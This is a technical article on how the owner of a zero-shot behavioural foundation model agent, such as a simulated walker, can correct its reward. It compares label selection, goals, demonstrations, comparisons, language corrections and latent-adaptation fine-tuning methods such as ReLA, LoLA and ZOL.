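In the experiments, the method performed better than the weaker bound suggests. Rupf and colleagues added a systematic error to the successor features, whose length is normally at most about 350. Performance fell as the error grew, but the agent did better than with random embeddings until the error reached about 1,000. They also enlarged the part of a Cheetah reward that the features could not express. On some tasks, OpTI-BFM's performance then fell slightly more than the reference policy's, probably because OpTI-BFM relies on the linear fit both to choose its states and to interpret their labels.

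### Applying it to the walker

All these experiments identify a whole task, usually from scratch, whereas the walker's owner already has an embedding for the old reward and wants to add one penalty. What follows is therefore analysis rather than an experimental result.

The old embedding should save most of the work. Because rewards add up, the agent can estimate the difference reward alone, starting from an estimate of zero, and add the result to the unscaled z_old:

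ψ(s, z)·(z_old + ẑ_diff) + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z)).

It then starts out as a competent runner and has to learn only what changed.

As an example, suppose that in the two-feature version only the weight of the low-torso marker is uncertain, that λ = 1 and β = 10, and that the agent can switch gaits at any step. A fourth gait, crawling, has a speed of 1.0 and always keeps the torso low. Each row of the table shows the agent's situation after the stated number of labels for low-torso steps.

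| Low-torso steps labelled | Estimated weight | Most favourable plausible weight | Crawling | Lurching | Upright run | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Crawling |
| 1 | −5.0 | +2.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | Lurching |
| 2 | −6.7 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | Lurching |
| 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| 4 | −8.0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Upright run |

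The agent finds the right gait after only four low-torso steps. But it begins by crawling, the worst of the four gaits under the corrected reward. It does this because it knows least about low torsos, and the rule is optimistic about anything unknown. This is harmless in a simulator. On a real machine, the agent would deliberately enter the posture that the owner wants to forbid, and with 50 features instead of two, it might do this much more often.

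A smaller β makes the agent more cautious. With β = 1, it starts by lurching and switches to the upright run after one low-torso step. But the ellipsoid does not contain the true weight of −10 at the start, so the regret bound no longer applies. In the experiments, β was never above 1 unless the labels were extremely noisy.

The owner should not warm-start the estimator with the old reward labels. Among 50,000 random states, about 50 have a low torso, and their old labels contain no penalty. With β = 10, the agent would need 29 low-torso steps instead of four to outweigh them. Rupf and colleagues observed a similar effect when they ran the walker for a single episode of 30,000 steps and began to raise or lower the target speed after an initial phase. An agent that weighted all labels equally had trouble following the change. Multiplying the weight of every old label by a factor slightly below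 1 at each step helped, but if labels faded too quickly, the agent remained uncertain and could settle on poor behaviour. The walker's owner knows when the reward changed and which part changed, so they can discard the outdated labels at once and keep the old reward through z_old.

Labelling by acting also changes which states dominate the fit. Tu and colleagues point out that least squares can be biased towards the majority of states in its sample. Low-torso states make up a far larger share of the lurch's recordings than of the pretraining data, so the penalty influences the estimate much more. The embedding may still be wrong about gaits that the agent has not tried. If an error makes one of these gaits look attractive, the agent will try it, receive labels there and correct the estimate. But when the features cannot fit all the gaits at once, the correction may make the estimate for the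 lurch wrong again. The weaker bound allows for this because it includes a constant loss per episode.

The opposite danger is that the agent never visits the harmful states. If the old policy lowered its torso in only one of every 10,000 steps, five episodes of that behaviour would have a 61% chance of containing no example. The exploration bonus helps only if the features distinguish a low torso from ordinary postures. In the grid experiments of *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, some features marked whole groups of cells, and once the agent had entered a group, it had no reason to explore the rest of it. If a low torso shares its features with harmless postures, labelling those postures also removes the bonus for lowering the torso.

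Even when the agent finds the penalty, it stops investigating once another gait looks better. In the table, the estimate stays at −8 because the upright run provides no further examples. This estimate is good enough for the present reward. But if the owner later multiplied the reward for speed by 3.5, a penalty of 8 would bring back the lurch, while the intended penalty of 10 would not. An owner who wants to reuse the penalty should collect more labels for it than the agent would request.

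### Planning the labels in advance

OpTI-BFM tries to earn reward while it learns, so it avoids states that would be informative but seem unrewarding. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, selects measurements only for how much they would reveal. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses it to learn a user's taste in images. The paper assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and computes a set of policies for generating image prompts before the user gives any feedback. The user then picks a favourite from each group of four images, and the method estimates the weights from these choices.

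The policies maximise a measure of the information that the answers will contain, regardless of whether the images are good. The measure can target the total squared error of all the weights (an A-design), the volume of the uncertainty region (a D-design) or the error in directions that matter for a particular use (a V-design). Schacht and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the best possible set of policies when the set of states is finite and the dynamics are known. An adaptive version recomputes the policies after each batch of answers.

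In the main test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and chose images in ten styles. The estimated weights predicted about 60% of its choices on new groups of images, compared with 25% for guessing. Random queries did worse as the number of training answers fell. The test involved no people or robots, so it gives little evidence about how many labels a robot's owner would save.

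A V-design suits the walker well because the owner mainly needs to know which gait is better. Let δ be the difference between the average features of the lurch and those of the upright run. The corrected reward ranks the two gaits by the sign of δ·z, and with equally noisy labels the variance of the estimate of δ·z is proportional to δᵀV⁻¹δ. The owner can compute δ from unlabelled recordings of the two gaits and then label the states that reduce this variance fastest. States whose labels only improve the estimate for standing still, for example, would come last.

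Correcting the reward may not require the agent to act at all. If the owner still has the pretraining data, a program can apply the rule for selective requests to the stored states. It ranks them by φᵀV⁻¹φ, selects the highest, updates V and repeats. A person could label 100 states chosen this way in about 12 minutes, without a robot having to fall. If some combination of features is active only when the torso is low, a low-torso state should be selected early, whereas a random sample needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of containing one. If no such combination exists, the program will probably miss these states, but then the features cannot express the penalty precisely anyway.

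## Correcting the agent with goals, demonstrations, comparisons or language

To label states, someone has to assign a value to the correction at each state. The walker's owner might find it easier to pick out a good posture, play a recording of a better run, choose between two recordings or say "keep your torso up". All of these can be turned into a task embedding, in some cases within seconds. But researchers have mostly tested them on whole tasks, where the input has to describe everything the agent should do. The owner wants to change only one thing about a gait that is otherwise fine.

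### Goal states

To send a forward-backward agent to a state g, the owner passes that state through the backward network:

z = B(g).

Giving the agent a goal state g is a special case of the averaging formula. If the reward is zero everywhere except at g, and is scaled so that its average over the data is 1, then E[r(s)B(s)] equals B(g). The owner has described the entire reward with one example, so there is no sampling error.

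The example must be a complete state. For the walker, this is 24 numbers, including velocities, so the owner would normally pick a stored state rather than write one down. Li and colleagues gave the backward network of their humanoid model a simulator state of 463 numbers, including the height of the body and the rotations and velocities of its parts. A photograph of the desired pose would not show all of these values.

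A Unitree G1 robot reached goal poses both in simulation and in the real world. Accuracy was measured in simulation, as the average error in joint positions. The deployable model's error was about 11% larger than that of an idealised version with full information. When the goal poces came from AMASS, a motion-capture collection not used in training, the error was a third larger again.

A goal is a poor way to correct the walker's gait because it replaces the reward for speed. If the owner picks a standing pose, the agent stands still. If the owner picks a frame from an upright run, the agent tries to return to that moment of the stride as often as possible. No single goal state can express "keep the speed, but avoid a low torso", because that correction rules out a few states and leaves the rest to the old reward.

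Because embeddings can be added, the owner can do better with examples of states to avoid. The walker's difference embedding is the average B-vector of the low-torso states, multiplied by the penalty of −10 and by their 0.1% share of the data. The owner could look through 100 frames of the lurch in about 12 minutes and find about 20 with a low torso. They would then average the B-vectors of those frames and subtract 0.01 times the result from the unscaled z_old. This assumes that low torsos in the lurch resemble those in the rest of the data. The factor of 0.01 also depends on how common low torsos are, so an owner who guesses 1% instead of 0.1% makes the penalty ten times too large.

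These few examples replace thousands of labels, but they don't make the features more expressive. With 50 dense features, the fitted penalty still cannot exceed 0.5 under the assumptions used earlier. The experiments by Li and colleagues used whole poses, motions and rewards, so they did not test how well subtracting an unwanted state works.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, sometimes with the actions taken in them. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, show several ways to turn one into an embedding. The simplest rewards each state according to how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the pretraining data. If ρ_E is the distribution of demonstrated states and ρ that of the data, then

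z = E_ρ[(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s))·B(s)] = E_ρE[B(s)].

With demonstrations, the data distribution cancels out and z is the average of B over the demonstrated states, so nobody has to label anything or keep the pretraining data.

Some alternatives search for a better z by gradient descent, starting from this average. Others compute z with a modified formula or change it while the agent moves. Pirotta and colleagues compared them on 21 tasks in four simulated environments, giving each method a single demonstration. A score of 100% means the agent earned as much reward as the demonstrator.

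| Method | How it chooses z | Walker | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages B over the demonstrated states | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Regularised average | Does the same with a reward of ρ_E/(ρ + ρ_E), which never exceeds 1 | 66.3% | 68.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | Makes the demonstrated actions as likely as possible | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| Feature matching | Matches the features that follow each demonstrated state | 65.6% | 50.9% |
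| Bellman residual | Makes the predicted features consistent from one demonstrated step to the next | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Moving goal | Sets z to B of the state 10 steps ahead in the demonstration | 68.2% | 76.6% |

On the walker, the methods that use the pretrained agent differ little, so the owner may as well use the plain average, which took less than five seconds. Behavioural cloning with the pretrained agent took about a minute and requires recorded actions. The best conventional method, TD3-IL, scored 73.2% on the walker and 70.0% overall, but it trained a new policy for every demonstration, which took seven hours on average. Behavioural cloning without a pretrained agent scored only 5.6% on the walker.

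Additional demonstrations made less difference to the forward-backward methods than to the others. Pirotta and colleagues point out that even unlimited demonstrations might not make a forward-backward agent optimal, because its pretrained networks are imperfect.

Correcting the agent may take only one demonstration, but producing that demonstration takes work. Pirotta and colleagues got theirs by training a conventional agent on the true reward of each task. To do the same, the walker's owner would have to write down the corrected reward and train a policy on it, and would then no longer need the demonstration. It would be easier to use a stored recording that happens to contain an upright run, or a run produced by another of the agent's own policies. Exploratory data, however, may contain no long or fast upright runs.

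Even a perfect demonstration is ambiguous. In the two-feature version of the walker, the upright run has an average speed of 2.5 and never lowers its torso, so its average features are (2.5, 0), which become z. Suppose the low-torso states in the data are mostly falls with an average speed of zero, so the two features are uncorrelated. The embedding then represents a reward proportional to speed. It gives low torsos zero weight, even though the demonstration avoids them, so the agent lurches.

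With richer features, the agent would copy the run more faithfully, including its speed, stride and posture, even though the owner never asked for that stride. If the agent knew another upright gait with a speed of 2.8, that gait would score higher under the corrected reward, but a faithful imitator would stay at 2.5.

The owner could also use a recording of the lurch as an example of what to avoid, and subtract a multiple of its average B-vector from z_old. Low torsos make up 20% of the recording and 0.1% of the data, so they are 200 times as common in the recording as in the data. Suppose the other 80% of the recording shows harmless forward-leaning postures, which make up 0.4% of the data. These are also 200 times as common in the recording, so if the features are exact, the agent receives the same penalty for leaning forward as for lowering its torso. The owner can avoid this by selecting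 only the low-torso frames, which specifies the posture to penalize.

### Following a recorded motion

Because the moving-goal method doesn't have to reduce a demonstration to a single reward, it can reproduce behaviour that depends on the order of states, such as a cycle of poses. Pirotta and colleagues tested this by having the walker copy random sequences of yoga poses, each held for 100 steps. The demonstrations jumped instantly between poses, so no policy could copy them exactly. The forward-backward agent scored 49.5, about the same as the 50.8 of an agent trained specifically to reach goals and well above the 17.6 of a transformer trained to predict actions.

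Li and colleagues use a similar method to make a humanoid follow recorded human movement. At each moment t, the embedding is the sum of B over a short stretch of the recording that lies ahead:

z_t = B(s_t) + B(s_t+1) + … + B(s_t+H).

The physical G1 tracked motions this way without further training and recovered naturally from large disturbances. In simulation, the average joint error was 1.08 on motions from the collection used in training and 1.03 on motions from AMASS, so tracking transferred to new recordings much better than pose reaching did. The model had learned from 40 recordings of people, each several minutes long and converted to fit the robot's body.

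With tracking, the walker's owner can show the agent how long a movement should last, which a reward for single states can't specify. If the torso may dip briefly but must not stay low for more than a second, a recording can show an acceptable dip. Tracking can produce an acceptable run, but it doesn't correct the reward. The agent copies one recording at that recording's speed, and the method doesn't produce a policy that the owner can use after the recording ends.

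### Comparisons

A person who cannot produce a better run may still recognise one. Suppose the owner watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better. Let Φ_A and Φ_B be the sums of the features over each clip. The usual statistical model of such choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ((Φ_A − Φ_B)·(z_old + w)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and w is the unknown correction. Fitting w is then a logistic regression with 50 unknowns. A small penalty on the length of w keeps it at zero until the owner's choices contradict the old reward, so the agent doesn't have to relearn that speed is good.

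The choice of pairs matters. If the owner compares an upright run with the lurch ten times, every pair has nearly the same feature difference, so the ten answers all give nearly the same information. Because the fit penalizes the length of w, the fitted w points along that difference. The corrected reward therefore penalizes not only low torsos but also leaning forward and, to some extent, speed, since these also distinguish the two gaits. Comparing two leaning runs that differ only in torso height would isolate torso height as the cause.

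Well-chosen clips can also reveal the size of the penalty, which a single comparison of the lurch and the upright run cannot. Suppose the owner sees variants of the lurch that all run at a speed of 3.0 but keep the torso low for different fractions of the time. If the penalty is p, a variant with the torso low for a fraction x of the time scores 3.0 − px, while the upright run scores 2.5. If the owner prefers the upright run to a variant that is low 10% of the time, but prefers a variant that is low 2.5% of the time to the upright run, then p is between 5 and 20. This works only if somebody can produce such variants.

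*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 human comparisons for each of several earlier tasks and none for the target task. For the benchmark's walking task, the earlier tasks were standing and running, so the total was 200 comparisons. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, there were three earlier tasks and 300 comparisons.

From these comparisons, PrefO2O learns a reward model and a compact description of how the preferred clip in each pair differs from the other. On the target task, it collects new pairs of clips and matches them with earlier pairs that differ in a similar way. If people preferred the more direct movement in the earlier pairs, it predicts that they would prefer it in the new pair too. It gives these predictions less weight when the preferences in the matching pairs conflict, or when the new pair is unlike any earlier pair.

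Wang and colleagues report that the system learned faster than other transfer methods and matched or exceeded agents trained with true rewards or preference labels. When the earlier tasks involved a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical Kinova arm, the trained policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and picked up and placed an object in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier transfer method, succeeded in 2 stacking trials and 1 pick-and-place trial.

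PrefO2O, however, is "zero-shot" only in the sense that it needs no human answers on the new task. It still trains a policy there by reinforcement learning and does not compute a task embedding. Its reward also depends on a window of recent steps, not on a single state, so it does not fit directly into the zero-shot inference formulas.

PrefO2O is also poorly suited to correcting a newly discovered error, because it assumes that people want the same things on the new task as on the old ones. If nobody who compared the earlier clips had reason to care about a low torso, the transferred preferences will not reflect that concern. If those people favoured fast lurches, that mistake will transfer too. Wang and colleagues say that handling preferences that depend on something absent from all the earlier tasks is an open problem, so the owner would have to supply new comparisons.

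### Editing inferred preferences

The main weakness of demonstrations and comparisons is that the system has to guess which difference mattered. It could state its guess and let the person correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this on choices between films and on moral dilemmas in *From Weights to Words*.

Their method first prompts a language model for reasons someone might prefer each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. A language model compares options along each dimension, and a regression uses these comparisons to find the matching direction in the options' numerical representation. The method can then describe a person's taste with ten weights instead of 4,096.

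In the experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. After every choice, two of the three groups saw three inferences, for instance that the person likes emotional films. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much the model's accuracy changed when predicting choices it had not been fitted to.

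| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing inferences, added to named dimensions | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Rating inferences on five levels, added to named dimensions | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the model had seen few choices, as is the case when an owner has just noticed an error. But people's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. Those who kept or removed inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the edited description, although it predicted their choices no better than the unedited one.

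If the walker's owner chose the upright run, the interface might respond with "prefers a higher torso", "prefers less forward lean" and "prefers lower speed". The owner would keep the first and remove the others, which takes a few seconds and resolves the ambiguity that a demonstration leaves. The owner should then watch the new gait before trusting the list, given how readily people approved of inaccurate descriptions.

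Wojtowicz and colleagues worked with text, though, and their method did not control an agent. Using it on a robot would require connecting each phrase with a direction in the agent's features. For torso height this is easy, since a program can compute the height in every stored state and fit the features to it. But this is the same regression used to infer a task embedding from labels, and an owner who can do it can also write the penalty directly. Editing would be more useful for qualities that no variable records, such as whether a movement looks alarming. A vision-language model could compare the clips in those cases.

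### Corrections in words

An instruction such as "keep your torso higher" names the difference that matters and leaves everything else alone. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, trained a model to interpret phrases of this kind. The model represents each recorded movement as a vector φ and each sentence as a vector ψ. In training, it sees two recordings and a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first, and minimises

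−log σ(ψ·(φ_second − φ_first)).

A sentence becomes a direction in the space of movements. On new recordings and sentences, the direction matched the described change in 84.9% of cases in one simulated environment and 82.9% in the other.

They then asked ten people to correct a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. In one experiment, the arm began with a poor movement and each person offered up to ten corrections, such as "avoid the pan better". After each correction, the system searched 32 recorded movements for the one that best matched the requested change. Participants were mostly positive about how quickly the robot adapted, but some needed many corrections, perhaps because the recordings did not include the movement they wanted. In simulation, the same procedure improved movements but did not reach the best available ones. Each step ignored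 the earlier corrections, so the system could go back and forth between good movements.

A second experiment used language corrections to learn a lasting reward, and compared this with learning from choices between two movements. Each of the ten participants gave 20 answers of each kind. They rated the language version 23.9% higher. Each language answer also took 11.3% less time, even though people had to type, because they watched one movement instead of two. Nine participants found language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more found comparisons convenient (eight, against six for language).

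This study comes closest to the owner's situation, since people started from an existing behaviour and changed one aspect of it, but the robot selected from recordings and did not use a zero-shot agent. Combining the method with such an agent looks straightforward. If ψ were a direction in the agent's own features, the owner could add a multiple of it to z_old. The sentence would not determine the size of the multiple, but the agent returns a policy for each value immediately, so the owner could try several and watch the results. Somebody would first have to collect paired recordings and descriptions for the walker. Yang and colleagues used 321 recordings and 496 sentences for the robot arm, and their model works only with the kinds of objects it saw in training.

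RLZero, by Sikchi and colleagues, uses a zero-shot agent and doesn't need paired descriptions. It turns a sentence into an embedding in three steps.

First, a video generator produces frames of the agent's body carrying out the instruction. The generator learns from the agent's unlabelled recordings, and a separate model, trained on internet video, links words to moving images.

The second step projects the video onto known states, because the generated frames are only pictures and some may show impossible postures. For each short stack of frames, the system finds the most similar moment in the agent's recordings and takes the full state stored there.

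The last step imitates the resulting sequence. Sikchi and colleagues use the reward log(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)), where ρ_E is now the distribution of the retrieved states, because it measures how closely a policy π matches them:

D(ρ_π, ρ_E) = D(ρ_π, ρ) − E_ρπ[log(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s))].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Earning more of this reward brings the policy closer to the imagined behaviour, as long as the policy does not also move further from the data. Once the system has estimated the ratio, least squares gives z without training the policy further.

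The instructions for the walker included "run like a human", "do lunges", "cartwheel" and "crawl like a worm". GPT-4o compared the resulting behaviour with that of a base policy trained on rewards from an image-language model. RLZero won 83.2% of these comparisons on average, against 76.8% for GenRL, which trains a new policy for each instruction. A win means that GPT-4o judged the behaviour closer to the instruction than the base policy's, but the agent did not necessarily succeed in carrying out the instruction.

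The imitation step also works with videos of bodies other than the agent's. Sikchi and colleagues produced policies from clips like those on YouTube, even for a simulated humanoid. The walker's owner could therefore show it a video of a person running upright, which solves the problem of finding a demonstration.

Even when the instruction describes only one change, the agent receives a whole new behaviour to copy, and a small correction could fail at any of the three steps. Given the prompt "run fast, but keep your torso up", the generator might produce a video of an ordinary run that is slower than the old one. Matching by overall visual similarity could then replace a frame with one in which the torso is a little lower, since this hardly changes the image. In the last step, the logarithm gives a strongly negative reward to states that are rarer in the video than in the data. That would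 discourage low torsos, but also every other posture that the generator left out.

Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids the exploitable rewards of vision-language models, because the agent has to match a fixed behaviour. This protects the owner only if the video shows the right behaviour. For the walker, it is simpler to give the sentence to a language model that writes reward code, because torso height is a recorded variable and the code can leave the speed reward unchanged.

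### The inputs side by side

Only the participants in Yang and colleagues' study corrected one aspect of an existing behaviour, and their robot had no task embedding to adjust. The other results come from whole tasks or from choices that involve no robot, so the third column below is based mainly on the formulas and the walker example.

| Input | What the person supplies | Can it carry the walker's correction? | Evidence |
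|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | One complete state | No, it replaces the speed reward | Poses reached by a physical humanoid (Li and colleagues) |
| States to avoid | About 20 examples and an estimate of how common such states are | Yes, if the features can express it | Follows from the averaging formula |
| Demonstration | One recording of an acceptable run | Only by copying the whole run | 66% to 70% of the demonstrator's reward on the walker (Pirotta and colleagues) |
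| Comparisons | Choices between clips that differ in torso height | Yes, if suitable clips exist | 100 choices per earlier task, followed by training a new policy (Wang and colleagues) |
| Edited preferences | Choices, plus a few seconds to correct each inference | Yes, if the phrases match directions in the features | Accuracy changes of −0.7 to +4.5 points on films and dilemmas (Wojtowicz and colleagues) |
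| Comparative language | A short sentence, after others have supplied paired recordings and descriptions | Yes, though not the size of the penalty | Ten people correcting a robot arm (Yang and colleagues) |
| Language through video | A sentence or a video | Unreliably, because the agent copies a whole new behaviour | 83.2% wins over a base policy (Sikchi and colleagues) |

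## What fine-tuning to the corrected reward costs in comparison

The walker's owner could train the agent further on the corrected reward instead of only looking for a new task embedding. This takes more computation and often more movement in the environment, but it might still be the better choice if it needs less information from people or produces a better gait.

### Three ways to keep training

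Offline retraining reuses the stored pretraining data. A program labels every stored transition with the corrected reward, and a conventional algorithm such as offline TD3 learns a single policy from the relabeled data. TD3 trains an actor network that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their value. The robot doesn't have to move, but its owner must still have the pretraining data. For the walker, retraining uses 5 million rewards.

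Full online fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot policy and adjusts all its parameters, usually millions of them, while the agent acts and collects rewards.

Latent adaptation also learns from new experience, but it changes only the task embedding, which has 50 to a few hundred numbers. Every embedding it tries selects a policy from pretraining. If none of those policies runs upright, latent adaptation can't produce an upright run, but retraining or full fine-tuning could.

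### ReLA and LoLA

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether zero-shot agents already contain better policies than the ones their inference formulas select. They developed two latent adaptation methods to search for these better policies.

ReLA (Residual Latent Adaptation) keeps the agent's own value estimate and learns only what that estimate leaves out. If z_new is the embedding of the corrected reward, the fitted reward is φ(s)·z_new, and the true action value of a policy π_z is

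Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)·z_new + Q_res(s, a),

where Q_res is the value of the leftover reward, r(s) − φ(s)·z_new. Suppose the features shrink the walker's penalty from 10 to 0.5 but fit everything else exactly. With γ = 0.98, the first term values constant lurching at 2.9/0.02 = 145, more than the 125 of the upright run. The leftover penalty of 9.5 applies in a fifth of the steps, so Q_res is −1.9/0.02 = −95. The sum is 50, which is the lurch's true value.

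A small network learns Q_res from the rewards the agent collects. It only has to correct for errors in the fitted reward, so it has two layers of 64 units, compared with 1,024 units per layer for a critic trained from scratch. ReLA then moves z in the direction that increases the estimated total value.

LoLA (Lookahead Latent Adaptation) keeps a normal distribution over embeddings, initially centred on z_new, and doesn't train a critic. It draws five embeddings, runs their policies from the same state for a fixed number of steps and adds up the discounted rewards. It uses the agent's pretrained value estimate for the rewards after the last step. LoLA then shifts the centre towards each embedding that did better than the average of the other four.

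Suppose four of the five embeddings produce the lurch and one produces the upright run. Over 100 steps, each lurch earns about 43 and the upright run about 108. The upright run is 65 above the average of the other four, and each lurch is 16 below the average of its other four, so the centre moves towards the upright run. The pretrained estimate still contains the shrunken penalty, but it does little harm because discounting reduces the estimate's weight to 0.13 after 100 steps.

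The five runs have to start from exactly the same state, which may come from the middle of an earlier run. A simulator can load such a state, but nobody can put a physical robot back into mid-stride with every joint moving at its former speed, so LoLA is essentially a method for simulators.

### Gains and early losses

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks, 45 for a simulated humanoid and 19 for the walker, the cheetah, the quadruped and a point mass. They started from four kinds of zero-shot agent and ran each method for 300 episodes.

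After 20 episodes, the policies adapted with LoLA scored about 10% higher than the zero-shot policies on the Control Suite tasks and 40% higher on the humanoid. Sikchi and colleagues report that the return on one humanoid task rose from 48.1 to 247.4 in ten episodes. Since the networks did not change, the agent must already have had the better policy.

Full fine-tuning made the agents worse at first, with scores dropping much further than with latent adaptation. Sikchi and colleagues started the actor from the zero-shot policy and in most versions trained a new critic from scratch. The humanoid lost its skills within a few updates and did not recover quickly. The researchers attribute such drops to a critic that learns only from new experience and makes errors that lead to bad updates to the actor. ReLA also had an early drop, mainly on the point mass, while LoLA improved almost steadily.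 An early drop only lengthens training in a simulator, but a physical walker would probably fall repeatedly.

LoLA was also much faster, processing about 2,200 steps per second, compared with about 14 for ReLA and the other methods. At these speeds, 300 walker episodes of 1,000 steps take just over two minutes with LoLA and about six hours with the others.

These gains may somewhat overstate what fine-tuning would achieve for a single correction, because Sikchi and colleagues chose the settings that worked best across the tasks for each kind of agent. An owner would need extra episodes with rewards to do the same. The owner should also keep the original z_new, because adding the next correction to the adapted embedding could give a wrong result. ReLA and LoLA reached similar scores with different embeddings, which shows that an adapted embedding selects a good policy but no longer represents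 the reward.

### Why the zero-shot policy falls short

Sikchi and colleagues also examined why the zero-shot policies were not the best available. They trained a critic from scratch for 3 million steps and used it to search for an embedding, with either the true reward or the reward reconstructed from the agent's features.

Searching offline with the reconstructed reward already improved two kinds of agent by about 10% to 15%. If pretraining had been perfect, the search would have found no improvement, because the selected policy would already have been optimal for that reward. Pretraining had therefore matched some policies poorly to their embeddings.

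The true reward gave consistently better results, so the errors in the fitted reward mattered too. When the agent acted in the environment and learned from the fitted reward, its scores sometimes fell. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the fitted reward was less accurate in states unlike the pretraining data. The walker's owner therefore can't save labels by training the agent online with the fitted reward, because the agent needs a reward source that stays accurate in the new states it reaches.

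ReLA did better in 200 episodes than this search did in 3 million online steps, probably because it started from the zero-shot embedding and the agent's own value estimate. In ablations, starting from the zero-shot embedding almost always helped early on. Li and colleagues also start from the zero-shot embedding, in their case of a humanoid pose, and improve it by sampling in a simulator.

### Newer results at test time

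Two papers from 2026 present methods that improve the embedding without new interaction, and both report much weaker results for ReLA and LoLA than Sikchi and colleagues did.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, introduced a method called ZOL. For each candidate z, it estimates how much more often π_z visits a state than the stored data do, and weights the state's reward accordingly:

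J(z) = E[w_z(s)(r(s) − r̄)], with w_z(s) = (1 − γ)W_z·B(s).

Here r̄ is the mean reward and W_z is the average of the forward network F over starting states. ZOL changes z to increase J(z), with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the original embedding. The table shows average returns on the Control Suite.

| Method | New episodes | Walker, 4 tasks | All 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
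| Forward-backward agent, zero-shot | 0 | 809 | 593 |
| ReLA | 300 | 671 | 586 |
| LoLA | 300 | 793 | 617 |
| ZOL | 0 | 822 | 627 |

On the walker, both online methods ended up scoring below the zero-shot policy. LoLA raised the running score from 454 to 481 but lowered the standing and walking scores. ZOL gained less than 2% on the walker.

ZOL would probably not fix the walker's shrunken penalty. With the weights exactly as written above,

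J(z) = (1 − γ)W_z·E[B(s)(r(s) − r̄)],

and the expectation is just the ordinary forward-backward embedding of the centred reward. Any detail that this embedding has lost is therefore missing from J(z) as well. In practice, ZOL also forces the weights to be positive, rescales them and limits their size, which breaks this exact identity and may recover some detail. In a small two-dimensional example with most of the data near the inner edge of a ring, Asadulaev and colleagues found that ordinary inference blurred rewards in the sparse regions, while ZOL reconstructed their shapes much better. But that example had no existing reward to compete with a rare penalty.

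Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares embedding ẑ and minimise

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λE[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·ẑ)²],

where G contains the high-reward states and N the rest. The first two terms raise the lowest fitted rewards in G and lower the highest ones in N. The last term keeps the fitted rewards close to the least-squares fit. The calculation takes about a second and improved 18 of 20 Control Suite tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks.

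The method targets an error like the walker's. A fast state with a low torso belongs in N, but its fitted reward is high because the features have shrunk the penalty. The method pushes such states down most strongly. But at 0.1% of the data, they compete with many harmless states whose true rewards are just below the threshold for G.

Tu and colleagues also gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task on OGBench, the set of maze and robot-arm tasks. Rewards are sparse in these tasks, so 20 episodes may contain little to learn from. Averaged over five kinds of features, the success rates were 28.7% for least squares, 20.8% for ReLA, 27.7% for LoLA and 35.1% for the new method, ZOL. With forward-backward features, however, ZOL scored 40.2%, slightly below the 40.8% of least squares.

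Both papers compared their own methods against ReLA and LoLA, and different settings could explain part of the disagreement with Sikchi and colleagues. Still, an owner can't count on a 10% gain from latent adaptation for a walker whose embedding already represents the reward well. The potential gain is larger when inference has selected a bad policy, as on the humanoid task where the return rose fivefold.

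### Fine-tuning needs rewards too

Fine-tuning also needs reward labels, because the agent learns by trial and error and somebody or something must supply the reward for each trial. If a person took 7 seconds to judge each step, labelling 20 walker episodes would take 39 hours, labelling 300 episodes would take 583 hours, and labelling all 5 million stored transitions for retraining would take 9,722 hours. The 50,000 labels for zero-shot inference would take 97 hours.

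None of these routes requires people to label every step by hand, because a reward model fitted to a few human judgements can label the rest. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits such a model to comparisons, but Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefO2O, note that people typically have to provide new comparisons for each new task. Fine-tuning with a reward model therefore also takes human effort to specify the reward.

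The same model can supply the corrected reward for every method. If 2,000 human labels are enough to train a model that recognises alarming movement, the owner can apply it to 50,000 stored states to compute an embedding, or to each step of an online run to fine-tune the policy. Both uses require the same human work, so by this argument a zero-shot agent saves computation and interaction but not the work of specifying the reward.

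*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses the same human preferences to find a task embedding for a fixed agent and to fine-tune the agent. It defines a loss that measures how well an embedding z agrees with a set of comparisons. Minimising this loss over z alone gives the task embedding for the fixed agent. The loss can also be used to fine-tune the forward and backward networks together with z, which the paper reports makes good embeddings easier to find.

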